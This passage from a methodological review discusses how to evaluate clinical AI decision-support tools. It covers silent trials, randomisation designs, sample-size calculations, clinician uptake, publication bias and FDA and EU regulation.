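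*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with hydronephrosis will need surgery. Hydronephrosis is a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine doesn't drain properly. It often goes away by itself, but doctors may follow infants for years with repeated scans and sometimes invasive tests.

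| Test | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out fifth of the original scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, after repair | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, retrained model | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney, mainly because the file format had changed. The original images were JPEGs, which discard some fine detail to save space, and the new ones were PNGs, which don't. The team first suspected a change in the patients, since the infants were younger than those in the original data (35 weeks on average instead of 61) and the affected side differed. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51, but saving the new images as JPEGs raised it to 0.85.

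That figure may be optimistic, because the team tried several repairs on the same scans. The second silent trial is better evidence because it used 711 new scans, but only 75 of them showed kidneys that needed surgery. At the sensitivity and specificity in the table, the model would flag about 73 of those 75 scans and 293 others, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

A silent trial can't show whether surgeons would change their plans after seeing a prediction, or whether the children would be better off. It also may not show whether a prediction is right. The Toronto team counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery, so surgeons' decisions defined the correct answer, much as clinicians' orders helped to define sepsis. If surgeons operated on some kidneys that would have recovered without surgery, a model that predicted those operations would be scored as correct.

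Silent trials also help with planning. They show how often the tool and physicians disagree and how common the outcome is, and they measure accuracy without the distortion that arises when clinicians respond to alerts. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an NHS team used a silent trial to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety documents. Silent trials have no standard method yet. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review that found huge variation in how researchers run them and what they measure.

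### Choosing the comparison

Once the tool works on live data, investigators have to decide what to compare it with. Suppose physicians alone make the right decision for 80% of patients, the tool alone for 90%, physicians with the tool for 85%, and physicians with a simple reminder of the guidelines for 84%.

| Comparison | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with the tool and physicians alone | Does giving physicians the tool help? | 85% and 80% |
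| Tool alone and physicians alone | Would it be better to let the tool decide? | 90% and 80% |
| Physicians with the tool and tool alone | Do physicians improve on the tool's advice? | 85% and 90% |
| Physicians with the tool and physicians with a simpler aid | Do the tool's predictions add anything to a reminder? | 85% and 84% |

A hospital deciding whether to introduce a tool needs the first comparison, which *Toward real‐world deployment of machine learning for health care* recommends. But if a free reminder is available, the last comparison matters more to the hospital's budget, because the reminder alone accounts for four of the five percentage points. INSPIRE and PETRUSHKA both lacked this last comparison.

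Letting a tool decide alone is hard to justify for most treatments, but researchers can use written cases to estimate how well it would do. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians chose treatments for invented sepsis patients, with AI advice on all but one case. To estimate how good the decisions would have been if clinicians had always followed the advice, the researchers sampled decisions that agreed with it from clinicians who hadn't seen it. This works for written cases because reviewers can score any decision, whereas with real patients researchers see only the outcome of the treatment that was given.

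In every comparison, the software should also run silently in the group without access, as it did in the 2025 study of AI Consult, so investigators can check whether physicians in that group were already doing what it would have recommended.

### What to randomise

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials of algorithms that advise people, more than half of them in medicine. Researchers randomised individual decision-makers in 189 of these trials, single decisions in 52, and groups of decision-makers in 11.

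Randomising patients needs the smallest sample, but if clinicians learn from the tool, their patients in the comparison group benefit too. Researchers call this contamination. Randomising clinicians reduces the problem, though colleagues still talk to each other and share patients. Randomising whole wards or hospitals reduces it further.

Investigators can also randomise periods of time. The protocol for *Enhanced PeriOperative Care and Health protection programme*, a trial of measures against surgical infections, assigns each day at each hospital to one kind of care, so the whole team works in the same way all day. This design would suit a tool that a team uses together, but on days without the tool, staff would still remember what they learned on days with it. SCREEN was a stepped-wedge trial, in which wards began showing the alert in a random order. Hospitals may be more willing to join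 such a trial because every ward eventually gets the tool.

Learning can bias a trial in either direction. Take a tool whose users gradually come to rely on it.

| Clinicians' experience | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had the tool | 20% |
| Using it for the first time | 15% |
| Using it after three months' experience | 17% |
| Working without it after three months' experience | 23% |

Over the long run, introducing the tool lowers the error rate from 20% to 17%, a gain of three percentage points. Once clinicians were used to the tool, a trial that randomised patients would compare the last two rows, assuming that part-time use changes clinicians as much as constant use. It would show a gain of six points, but half of that would be only because clinicians had become worse at working alone. If they had instead learned from the tool and had an error rate of 18% without it, the same trial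 would show a gain of one point.

Only 51 of the 274 trials examined changes of this kind. Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that can measure all four rows of the table. Some clinicians always have the tool, some never do, and others gain or lose it at random times. The design's drawback is that it spreads clinicians over many small groups. In simulations where clinicians slowly became more deferential, to estimate the tool's overall effect more accurately than randomising decisions did, the design needed at least about 175 clinicians if the drift was strong and about 3,700 if it was weak. The median trial in the review had 89 clinicians. Investigators who need only the overall effect can more simply randomise clinicians to have the tool throughout or not at all.

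Randomising groups creates another risk if staff recruit patients after learning their group's assignment. Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, consider this more serious than contamination, the problem that investigators usually randomise groups to avoid. In AID-ME, clinicians with the tool recruited more than twice as many patients as those without it. Investigators can avoid this recruitment problem by including every eligible patient automatically from the hospital's records, as SCREEN did.

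### Randomising only the disagreements

When a tool and a physician choose the same treatment, showing the physician the tool's choice will seldom change the patient's care. Such patients make a trial larger without adding much information. A more efficient trial randomises only the patients for whom the two choices differ:

1. The physician examines the patient and enters a choice.
2. The software compares this with its own choice, which stays hidden.
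3. If the choices match, the physician goes ahead and the patient stays out of the randomised comparison.
4. If they differ, the computer decides at random whether to show the tool's choice.
5. The physician makes the final decision, and investigators follow both randomised groups.

A trial can need far fewer patients if it randomizes only those for whom the tool and the physician disagree. Suppose they disagree on 20% of patients. Treatment fails for 5% of these patients if the tool's choice stays hidden and for 3% if the physician sees it. It fails for 1.25% of the other patients either way. The overall failure rate is then 2.0% without the tool and 1.6% with it, so a trial that randomized all patients would have to detect a difference of 0.4 percentage points instead of 2.

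| | Randomise everyone | Randomise disagreements only |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate without and with the tool | 2.0% and 1.6% | 5.0% and 3.0% |
| Patients randomised per group | 17,300 | 1,500 |
| Patients for whom physicians enter a choice | none | 15,000 |

The physician has to enter a choice before seeing the tool's recommendation. Otherwise some physicians would record the recommendation as their own choice, and the disagreements that the trial is meant to study would disappear from the data.

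Recording the physician's first choice is useful in other designs too, but it doesn't replace randomisation. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 physicians planned care for a patient with chest pain before and after getting AI assistance. People sometimes change their minds just from thinking again, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate that from the effect of the advice. A disagreement-only trial could separate them by asking physicians in both groups to confirm their choice, but showing the tool's advice to only one group.

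One weakness of this design is that physicians might assume the tool agrees with them whenever the software shows nothing. In the example, the tool and the physician agree on 80 of every 100 patients, and the software hides 10 of the 20 disagreements. The software would therefore show nothing for 90 patients, and the tool would agree with the physician on 80 of them. Physicians in the comparison group could then feel reassured about a choice that the tool disagreed with.

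Each physician also sees advice for some patients and not for others, so what they learn from the advice can change how they treat the patients without it and bias the comparison. If physicians were randomised instead, those with the tool may come to disagree with it less often. In the 2025 study of AI Consult, clinicians with the tool gradually triggered fewer red alerts at the first check. If that happened here, the remaining disagreements in the two groups would no longer involve similar patients.

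Entering a choice also takes time, so the design suits single decisions that physicians already record, such as an antibiotic order, better than a vasopressor dose that they adjust every hour.

### How many patients a trial needs

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, a standard formula gives the number of patients per group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates without and with the tool. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Treatment failed for about 2.0% of patients in the Kenyan trial. To detect a fall to 1.6%, investigators would need 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0157) ÷ 0.004², or about 17,300 patients per group.

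This assumes that patients are independent of one another. Patients who share a clinician also share that clinician's habits, and often a neighbourhood and a clinic. The intracluster correlation measures how much more alike their outcomes are than those of patients with different clinicians. If clinicians are the unit of randomisation, the sample has to grow by a factor of:

1 + (patients per clinician − 1) × correlation

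With 91 patients per clinician, as in Kenya, and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9. The trial then needs about 32,900 patients and 360 clinicians per group, whereas the Kenyan trial had 103 clinicians in total.

Each additional patient from the same clinician adds less information. At this correlation, 91 patients of one clinician provide as much information as 48 independent patients, and 910 provide as much as 90. The limit is 100, so the trial would need at least 173 clinicians per group however many patients each one saw.

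Randomising patients avoids the larger sample that clustering requires but risks contamination, which shrinks the difference between the groups. If 27% of the tool's benefit reaches the comparison group, the remaining difference is 73% as large. The sample then has to grow by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.73², or about 1.9, the same as for clustering. *Evaluation of a decision aid for prenatal testing of fetal abnormalities* gives a similar rule of thumb, that randomising groups is justified when the risk of contamination exceeds 30%. But the level of contamination at which both designs need the same sample size depends on the correlation and the number of patients per clinician. A larger sample makes the difference easier to detect, but the trial would still underestimate the tool's benefit.

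Low uptake also increases the sample size a trial needs. If physicians use the tool half as often as expected and the benefit halves, the failure rate falls only to 1.8%. The trial then needs about 73,100 patients per group before allowing for clustering and 139,000 after. That is about four times as many as with the expected benefit, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference in failure rates.

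### When physicians stop opening the tool

Doctors' use of a tool can fall quickly even if its advice is good. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a decision-support system that combines several language models. The study followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel units of a busy emergency department, one with the software and one without. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate.

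Use of the software fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and each additional hour on shift lowered a physician's odds of opening it by 28% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, a physician who opened it for 68% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 30% after five hours and 13% after eight.

Yesil attributes the overall decline in use to fatigue, but hours on shift reset each day, so fatigue within a shift doesn't explain a decline from week to week. The novelty may have worn off, or physicians may have learned which patients the tool helped with. They were much more likely to use it for radiology consultations (odds ratio 2.98).

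Average length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units. This is weak evidence that the software made no difference, because each group had only one unit, and other differences between the units could have hidden an effect.

The fall in use is the most important result for someone planning a trial. If investigators expected 68% uptake and got 30%, and the benefit shrank in proportion, they would need about five times as many patients. The benefit would shrink less if physicians kept using the tool for the patients it helps most. A pilot that lasts a few days could miss the decline, so investigators should log use by hour and by week until it levels off.

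Few published studies help in estimating uptake before a trial. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a review of 50 studies, found that only six reported uptake, which ranged from 45% to 89% of eligible cases.

### Blinding, outcomes and safety

Clinicians nearly always know whether they have the tool, but the people who assess outcomes need not know. Blinding them matters much more for judgements, such as whether a treatment plan was appropriate, than for deaths. Investigators should also conceal the next allocation from anyone who enrols patients. In *Web-Based Personalized Machine Learning Recommendations to Enhance Shared Decision-Making*, a trial about prostate cancer screening, staff learned a participant's group only after they had entered and locked the baseline data.

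The main outcome should matter to patients and be something the tool could plausibly change. It should also be unaffected by changes in how clinicians record or diagnose illness, which is why SCREEN counted deaths among everyone on the wards. Researchers often choose process measures instead because trials that use them need far fewer patients. In the 2025 study of AI Consult, treatment errors occurred in 57% of visits in one group and 49% in the other. A trial could detect that difference with about 600 independent patients per group, but would need 17,300 per group to detect the difference in treatment failure.

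Clustering reduces this advantage, because decisions depend more on the clinician than patients' recoveries do. The sepsis experiment with written cases allowed for correlations of 0.1 to 0.4 in the quality of decisions by the same clinician. With 91 patients per clinician, a correlation of 0.1 multiplies the required sample by 10, to about 6,000 patients per group. The trial would still be much cheaper than one measuring treatment failure, but its question is less important.

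Trials also need a plan for detecting harm early. An independent committee usually reviews the results as they accumulate, using limits that the investigators set in advance, such as MASAI's minimum rate of cancer detection. Setting limits in advance helps prevent false alarms. If the tool had no effect and the committee checked the results five times, stopping as soon as the p-value fell below 0.05, the chance of stopping by mistake would be about 14%, compared with 5% for a single check.

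Even a careful committee can miss rare harms. The SHAKED study found no adverse events, but when no harm occurs in n patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Even if all 1,138 patients had been in the unit with the software, a harm affecting one patient in 380 would be compatible with that result. Investigators can learn more by reviewing each case in which a clinician abandoned a correct decision after seeing the tool's advice. They can do this only if they recorded the clinician's first decision.

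### Freezing or updating the model

The simplest approach is to use the same version of the model throughout the trial. The prostate screening researchers retrained theirs after every 20 new participants until its AUC reached 0.80, and only then began randomising. This separates development from testing, although the first score above a target can be high by chance. The bigger drawback of freezing a model is that a better version may exist by the end of a long trial.

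A trial of an old version of a tool can sometimes provide evidence about a new one, and *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) explains when. Suppose a trial tests alerts that appear when a patient's predicted risk exceeds 40%, and the hospital later wants to raise the threshold to 50%. Investigators can estimate the effect of the new threshold because the trial included patients above 50% who had alerts, and patients between 40% and 50% in the comparison group who had none. They can't estimate the effect of lowering the threshold to 30%, because nobody with a risk between 30% and 40% had an alert in either group.

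Clinicians may trust a model more if it has raised fewer false alarms and respond more readily to its alerts, so the same alert for the same patient can have a different effect depending on which model it comes from. Chen and Oberst assume that a more accurate model never makes outcomes worse when its output is the same. Investigators can test this assumption by including two versions of the model in the trial and comparing outcomes among patients for whom both versions give the same output.

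*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to recruitment. The trial of a new model reuses data from patients in the old model's trial whom both models rate as high-risk, and recruits mainly patients whom only the new model rates as high-risk. In a simulated series of breast screening trials, this cut enrolment by 46.6% and saved more than $2.8 million. The method requires similar patients in both trials, the same outcome measure and clinicians who follow the recommendations. The last condition is doubtful for any tool whose use falls as sharply as SHAKED's did.

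A study can also do without randomisation and let the model change while it runs. In *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) compare patients just above the threshold for an intervention with those just below it, and allow both the model and the threshold to change. In one simulation, the method estimated that referral raised attendance at a prevention programme by 24.0 percentage points, when the true effect was 24.7. But the method has the same limits as the tumour-size comparison that Beumer and colleagues proposed for liver cancer, so it would suit automatic referrals better than advice that a physician can ignore.

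### Analysing patients by allocation

The main analysis should keep everyone in their allocated group, even when use of the tool falls. If it instead compared patients whose physicians opened the tool with everyone else, the first group in the SHAKED study would contain more radiology consultations and more patients seen early in a shift. The tool might then look harmful because physicians used it for harder cases, or helpful because they were less tired when they used it.

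Investigators can then estimate how much the tool helped when it changed a decision. Suppose treatment failure is 0.4 percentage points lower in the tool group, and 90% of that group's decisions match the tool's recommendation, compared with 80% in the other group. The tool changed about 10% of decisions, so it reduced treatment failure among those cases by an average of 0.4 ÷ 0.10, or four percentage points. Wang and Baiocchi show that this calculation is valid if the tool affects patients only through that decision and never causes a physician to decide against its recommendation.

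The benefit per changed decision helps investigators decide what to do next. If it is large but few decisions changed, they can work on uptake. If it is close to zero, getting more physicians to follow the same advice is unlikely to help.

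## Does every tool need a randomised trial?

Few clinical AI tools go through a randomised trial. Researchers at the University of North Carolina examined 521 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2022, MedTech Dive reports, and found no published clinical validation data for 226 of them (43%). Another 144 had retrospective tests and 148 had prospective ones, but only 22 of the 148 had a randomised trial. The researchers also used "prospective" loosely. Sammy Chouffani El Fassi, the study's first author, said it would be enough to count if a doctor used an AI-equipped ultrasound probe on a patient and rated its usefulness from 1 to 5.

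Newer counts find trials for an even smaller share of devices. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) read the public summaries of 903 devices authorised by August 2024. Of the 505 that reported a clinical performance study, 193 had a retrospective study, 41 a prospective one and 12 a randomised one. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices authorised by December 2025 to a registered trial. The main outcome was accuracy or another surrogate in 28 of those trials, a process measure in three and a patient outcome in three.

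The real number of trials is probably higher, because Abulibdeh and colleagues took trial registrations from links in the FDA's summaries, which would usually miss a trial that began after authorisation. They also didn't record how independently each device acts. More than three quarters of the devices are for radiology, and software that only measures something on a scan may not need a trial of its own. The count therefore shows that trials are rare, but not how many devices lack a trial they need.

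Research on new models has the same gap. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (Feng, 2026) audited 177 studies of models that combine several kinds of data, such as a scan and blood results. The combined model usually beat a model with one kind of data, typically by about 0.04 in AUC. No study had run its model prospectively, even silently, and only an estimated 22% had examined whether the predictions could improve decisions, for example by calculating net benefit. Yet 84% of the older studies and an estimated 88% of the newer ones claimed the model could be clinically useful or would improve care.

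Those percentages look worse than they are because they include cautious statements that a model "may" support decisions. The claims hardly depended on the evidence, which is more worrying. Studies with neither a decision analysis nor a prospective test made them about as often as the rest. Studies that had calculated net benefit were far more likely to state outright that the model would improve care (an estimated 32%, against 7% of the others), although net benefit assumes a treatment effect rather than measuring one.

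### Why most published trials are positive

*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) found 86 trials published between 2018 and November 2023. Of these, 70 (81%) had a favourable main result, but 54 took place at a single centre, and the median trial analysed 359 patients. In 46 trials, the main outcome was how well clinicians or the software detected or measured something, such as the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp.

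An 81% success rate is suspiciously high. Investigators usually plan a trial to have an 80% or 90% chance of detecting the effect they hope for. So even if every tool worked exactly as hoped, 10% to 20% of trials would fail to show it. Either nearly all the tools worked at least that well, or many unsuccessful trials are missing from the literature.

Selective publication alone could produce such a figure. Suppose researchers complete 100 trials and half are positive. If they publish all 50 positive trials and only 12 of the others, 81% of the published trials are positive (50 of 62). Nobody knows the true numbers for AI, but Han and colleagues consider publication bias likely.

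Developers also choose which tools to test and what to measure. Industry sponsored 32 of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, and a company has little reason to pay for a trial it expects its tool to fail. Outcomes close to the software's output are also easier to improve. Software that marks polyps on a screen will probably help doctors find more polyps, but it may or may not prevent cancers.

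Many of the trials also repeat one another. Colonoscopy and other digestive medicine account for 37 of the 86 trials, and four groups ran 24 of those. This repetition limits how far the results apply to other tools, but it doesn't explain the high success rate, because 41 of the other 49 trials (84%) were favourable.

The evidence in heart care is similar. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, a 2026 meta-analysis by Ong, Johnson and Leeson, found 31 randomised trials with almost 1.7 million patients. Twenty-two (71%) reported a significant benefit, mostly on process measures, and only seven had a low risk of bias. The most promising result was a large effect on a patient outcome. Patients had 26% fewer major cardiovascular events when clinicians used software that analyses images (95% confidence interval 4% to 42%). However, Ong and colleagues rate the certainty of all their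 evidence as low or very low. For AI-read electrocardiograms, results varied so much between trials that the pooled effect on detecting heart failure could be anything from a 30% fall to more than a doubling.

### A certified tool that saved time

Randomised trials can also leave out patients. The ALLIANCE trial, which Kremer, Knitza and colleagues posted as a preprint in 2026, tested Prof. Valmed, a language-model system that has carried the European Union's CE mark since March 2025. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 physicians in Germany and Norway diagnosed three written cases of rare diseases, taken from published reports. Half could use Prof. Valmed. The others could use any resource except a language model, according to the trial's registration on Syfrah.

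| | With Prof. Valmed | With other resources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first diagnosis before looking anything up | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct first diagnosis afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among up to three suggestions | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The physicians with Prof. Valmed were no more accurate than the other group but took less than half as long. Both groups improved by about the same amount, so Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) is too harsh in concluding that such tools only speed up confident mistakes. The system's own first diagnosis was right only a third of the time, so physicians who relied on it could hardly do better. But physicians using the tool did become overconfident. Their average confidence was 57%, although they were right in only 33% of cases.

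The trial is also too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. The percentages imply 42 correct first diagnoses out of 126 with the tool and 42 out of 120 without it. By a rough calculation that treats the answers as independent, the tool's true effect could be anything from a 14-percentage-point drop in accuracy to a 10-point gain.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised study of another tool. Physicians in that study included the right diagnosis among three suggestions 12.3 percentage points more often with AI help (confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The gain on the same measure in ALLIANCE was similar, at 10 points, but not statistically significant, so the two results may not conflict. The comparison groups also differed, since ALLIANCE physicians without AI could look things up. Neither study shows whether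 real patients would get the right treatment sooner.

### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

Prof. Valmed had been on sale for well over a year before the ALLIANCE results appeared. European and American regulators allow this because they don't require a randomised trial of every AI tool.

In the United States, most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The earlier product may have had little clinical testing. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which does require clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

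The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a non-binding draft that sets out what manufacturers of AI devices should submit. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary, says the draft recommends submitting evidence that a device is accurate, reliable and repeatable, including in specific groups of patients. Another firm's summary, Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*, notes that the draft also covers when a study should test the clinician and the device together, which would go further than testing the software alone. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

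The FDA's final guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a model in advance, so that each change doesn't need a new authorisation. This makes it easier to fix a model, but it also means that hospitals may soon be using a different version from the one that researchers tested.

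The rules for generative AI, which includes language models, are still undecided. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper and asked for views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper ranks devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The agency received more than 500 comments (RAPS's *GenAI*). Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has separately called for Congress to write distinct rules for models that academic hospitals build for their own use (RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*).

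The European Union's AI Act treats software that informs clinical decisions as high-risk. The manufacturer must therefore pass a conformity assessment and meet requirements on transparency and human oversight, as *RISED* explains (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026). The EU's medical device law also applies, but *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* finds that it doesn't specify how to study an AI device. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* likewise says that regulators have given too little guidance on clinical evaluation methods.

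Researchers have written their own guidelines, which cover how to report a study:

| Guideline | Type of study it covers |
|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Developing a prediction model or testing its accuracy |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early, small-scale use by clinicians in live care |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | A randomised trial of an AI tool |

These guidelines make it easier to judge a study. Under CONSORT-AI, for example, investigators should state which version of the software they tested and how clinicians used its output. But Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that none of the guidelines sets a minimum level of performance for a tool. A paper can follow TRIPOD+AI perfectly and still describe a useless model. Researchers also often ignore the guidelines. Of the 63 trials in Han and colleagues' review that were published since the start of 2021, only 12 cited CONSORT-AI.

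### What trials can prevent

Neither regulators nor guidelines require proof of benefit. One argument for requiring it is that nobody can reliably predict what clinicians will do with a tool. In the antidepressant experiment with a simulated tool, clinicians with good advice chose no better than clinicians without it. In the SHAKED study, emergency doctors opened their software less and less. Testing only the software would not have revealed either effect.

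Potential harm is another reason to run a trial. In a study of 950 AI devices, reported by MedTech Dive, 60 had been recalled, and devices without clinical validation were recalled more often. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, said the vast majority of recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials. This is weak evidence for trials in particular, because the vast majority of all AI devices haven't either. The most common causes of recall were diagnostic or measurement errors, which a good accuracy test on new patients might have caught. A recall is also unlikely when software works as designed but leads clinicians to abandon correct decisions, which is the kind of harm a randomised comparison is best at finding.

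Trials can also save money. By 2015, the United States was spending more than $400 million a year on computer-aided detection for mammograms, with no measurable improvement in screening. England's EDITH trial of newer software will cost less than the United States was spending every two weeks.

Whether a trial is worth its cost depends on how uncertain the benefit is and how long the tool will be used. Suppose a health system would spend $20 million a year on a tool. If the tool works, its benefit is worth $50 million a year, but there is a 40% chance that it does nothing. A two-year trial costs $10 million and correctly shows whether the tool works. The table shows the expected gain, after costs, from three ways to proceed.

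| | Tool lasts five years | Tool lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy it for every clinic at once | $50 million | $30 million |
| Run the trial first, with almost no use elsewhere | $44 million | $8 million |
| Give it to a random half of clinics, then decide | $54 million | $18 million |

Buying the tool immediately gains an average of $10 million a year (0.6 × 50 − 20). Waiting for a trial avoids paying for a useless tool but loses two years of benefit from a useful one. Giving the tool to half the clinics recovers some of that benefit and still provides a comparison group, so this is the best choice if the tool lasts five years. If developers replace the tool after three years, the result comes too late to be worth the cost.

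If the chance that the tool does nothing rises to 60%, buying at once gains nothing on average, and a trial is worth running even for the three-year tool. The example leaves out the possibility that the tool does harm, and including it would strengthen the case for a trial.

### Where trials cost too much or come too late

Opponents of a universal requirement worry about these delays. Coleman (2026), writing for the Paragon Institute, a health policy think tank, accepts that doubts about AI devices' accuracy are reasonable but warns against slowing progress or imposing a remedy that doesn't work. The Chamber of Commerce, which represents manufacturers among others, says that badly designed rules could keep useful tools from patients. Their concerns about cost and delay have merit, but a tool isn't effective just because testing it would be expensive or slow.

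The difficulty is greatest when the outcome is rare. Suppose a tool cuts the rate of a serious complication by a fifth, from 1 in 1,000 patients to 0.8 in 1,000. Investigators would need about 353,000 patients per group, by the sample-size formula given earlier. Few developers could afford that. A smaller trial would probably detect no effect, even if the tool worked.

A fixed minimum trial size wouldn't solve this. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose requiring manufacturers to test each device after it goes on sale, in a trial at several centres that enrols at least 2,000 patients and measures a patient outcome. In primary care like Penda's, where treatment fails for about 2% of patients, a trial that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the tool prevented about 70% of failures. Applying the rule to all 1,357 devices would take at least 2.7 million patients, and many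 of the trials would still be inconclusive.

Even if a trial is affordable, the software may be obsolete before it ends, as Abulibdeh and colleagues, who want more trials, acknowledge. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues go further and argue that trials are often too costly, slow and rigid for models that developers update routinely. This objection is strongest when an update changes which patients get treatment or how clinicians respond. If a new version only runs faster, or gives the same advice to nearly everyone, much of the old trial's evidence still applies.

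### Measurements whose use is already proven

Some tools may not need a trial that measures patient outcomes because they do a job that earlier trials have shown to be useful. One example is software that measures the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. Doctors use this number to decide who should receive certain heart failure drugs, and randomised trials have shown that those drugs save lives. If the software measures ejection fraction at least as well as existing methods, doctors can expect the drugs to work as before.

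*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Ultrasound* describes a blinded randomised trial, at one centre, of software that takes measurements from ultrasound scans. Cardiologists substantially corrected the software's measurements less often than those of sonographers, the specialists who normally take them. This comparison doesn't strictly require randomisation, because researchers can have the software and a sonographer measure the same scan. Han and colleagues recommend this method for many imaging tools because it judges both on identical patients. It doesn't work for colonoscopy, because the doctor removes a polyp on finding it and can't look for it again.

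The same review describes PROTEUS, a trial at 20 British centres of software that reads ultrasound scans of the heart under stress. Doctors used its output to decide whom to refer for invasive coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries through a catheter. The trial failed to show that decisions made with the software were no worse than decisions made without it, though this doesn't prove that they were worse. Evidence about the scan reading alone could not have settled the question, because the decision depends on how doctors combine the software's output with everything else they know.

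If a tool is more accurate than the existing test, researchers can also combine that result with evidence from treatment trials. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, the existing test finds 80 of them and the new tool finds 90. If trials show that treatment lowers deaths from 20% to 15%, treating the extra ten patients should prevent 0.5 deaths per 1,000 people tested, before subtracting any harm from additional false alarms.

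This calculation assumes that the extra patients are as ill as those in the treatment trials and respond as well to treatment. But they may have been missed because their disease was mild. If only 4% of them would have died without treatment, and treatment still lowers that risk by a quarter, it prevents 0.1 deaths instead of 0.5. This is also a concern in mammography, because some of the extra cancers that software helps radiologists find might never have caused harm. A cheap tool can cause the same problem if doctors start testing people they wouldn't have tested before.

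### Estimating the benefit in other ways

Without a conclusive treatment trial, researchers can put their best estimates into a decision model. The simplest model is the multiplication used at the start, which gave 10 bad outcomes averted per 1,000 patients. But suppose the tool could correct 5% to 15% of decisions, physicians would accept 25% to 75% of the corrections, and each accepted correction would lower the risk of a bad outcome by 10 to 30 percentage points. The estimate would then range from about 1 to 34 bad outcomes averted per 1,000 patients.

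A range that wide can't show that a tool works, but a decision model can show that a planned trial is unlikely to succeed. The PReDicT investigators could have used the accuracy known from development, in a calculation like the one given earlier, to see that the gain they designed the trial to detect was very unlikely. However, a decision model depends on assumptions about clinicians' behaviour, which are usually its least certain.

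A staggered roll-out gives direct evidence of a tool's effect. If the order in which hospitals get the tool is random, as in SCREEN, the roll-out is a randomised trial, and it costs less when the hospitals were going to buy the tool anyway. Investigators still have to separate the tool's effect from other changes over time.

Without randomisation, researchers also have to assume that outcomes at the early and late hospitals would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Suppose mortality falls from 10% to 8% at hospitals that already have the tool and from 10% to 9% at those still waiting. The apparent effect is a reduction of one percentage point. But the early hospitals may also have been hiring more nurses, which could explain the whole difference. Researchers can check whether the two groups followed the same trend in earlier years, but even if they did, their trends could have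 diverged later for reasons unrelated to the tool.

Observational impact studies use the records of a tool already in use to compare patients whose clinicians used it with patients whose clinicians didn't. The comparison is reliable only if the records include everything that influenced both use and outcomes. Researchers also need to know who used the tool, which Yang and colleagues show is hard to establish. A clinician may not have seen the risk score stored in a database before deciding, and may have chosen the recommended treatment for other reasons. If 70% of treatments already matched what the tool would have advised, and 75% match after its introduction, an analyst who attributes every match to the tool credits it with 75% of decisions, when it may have changed only 5%.

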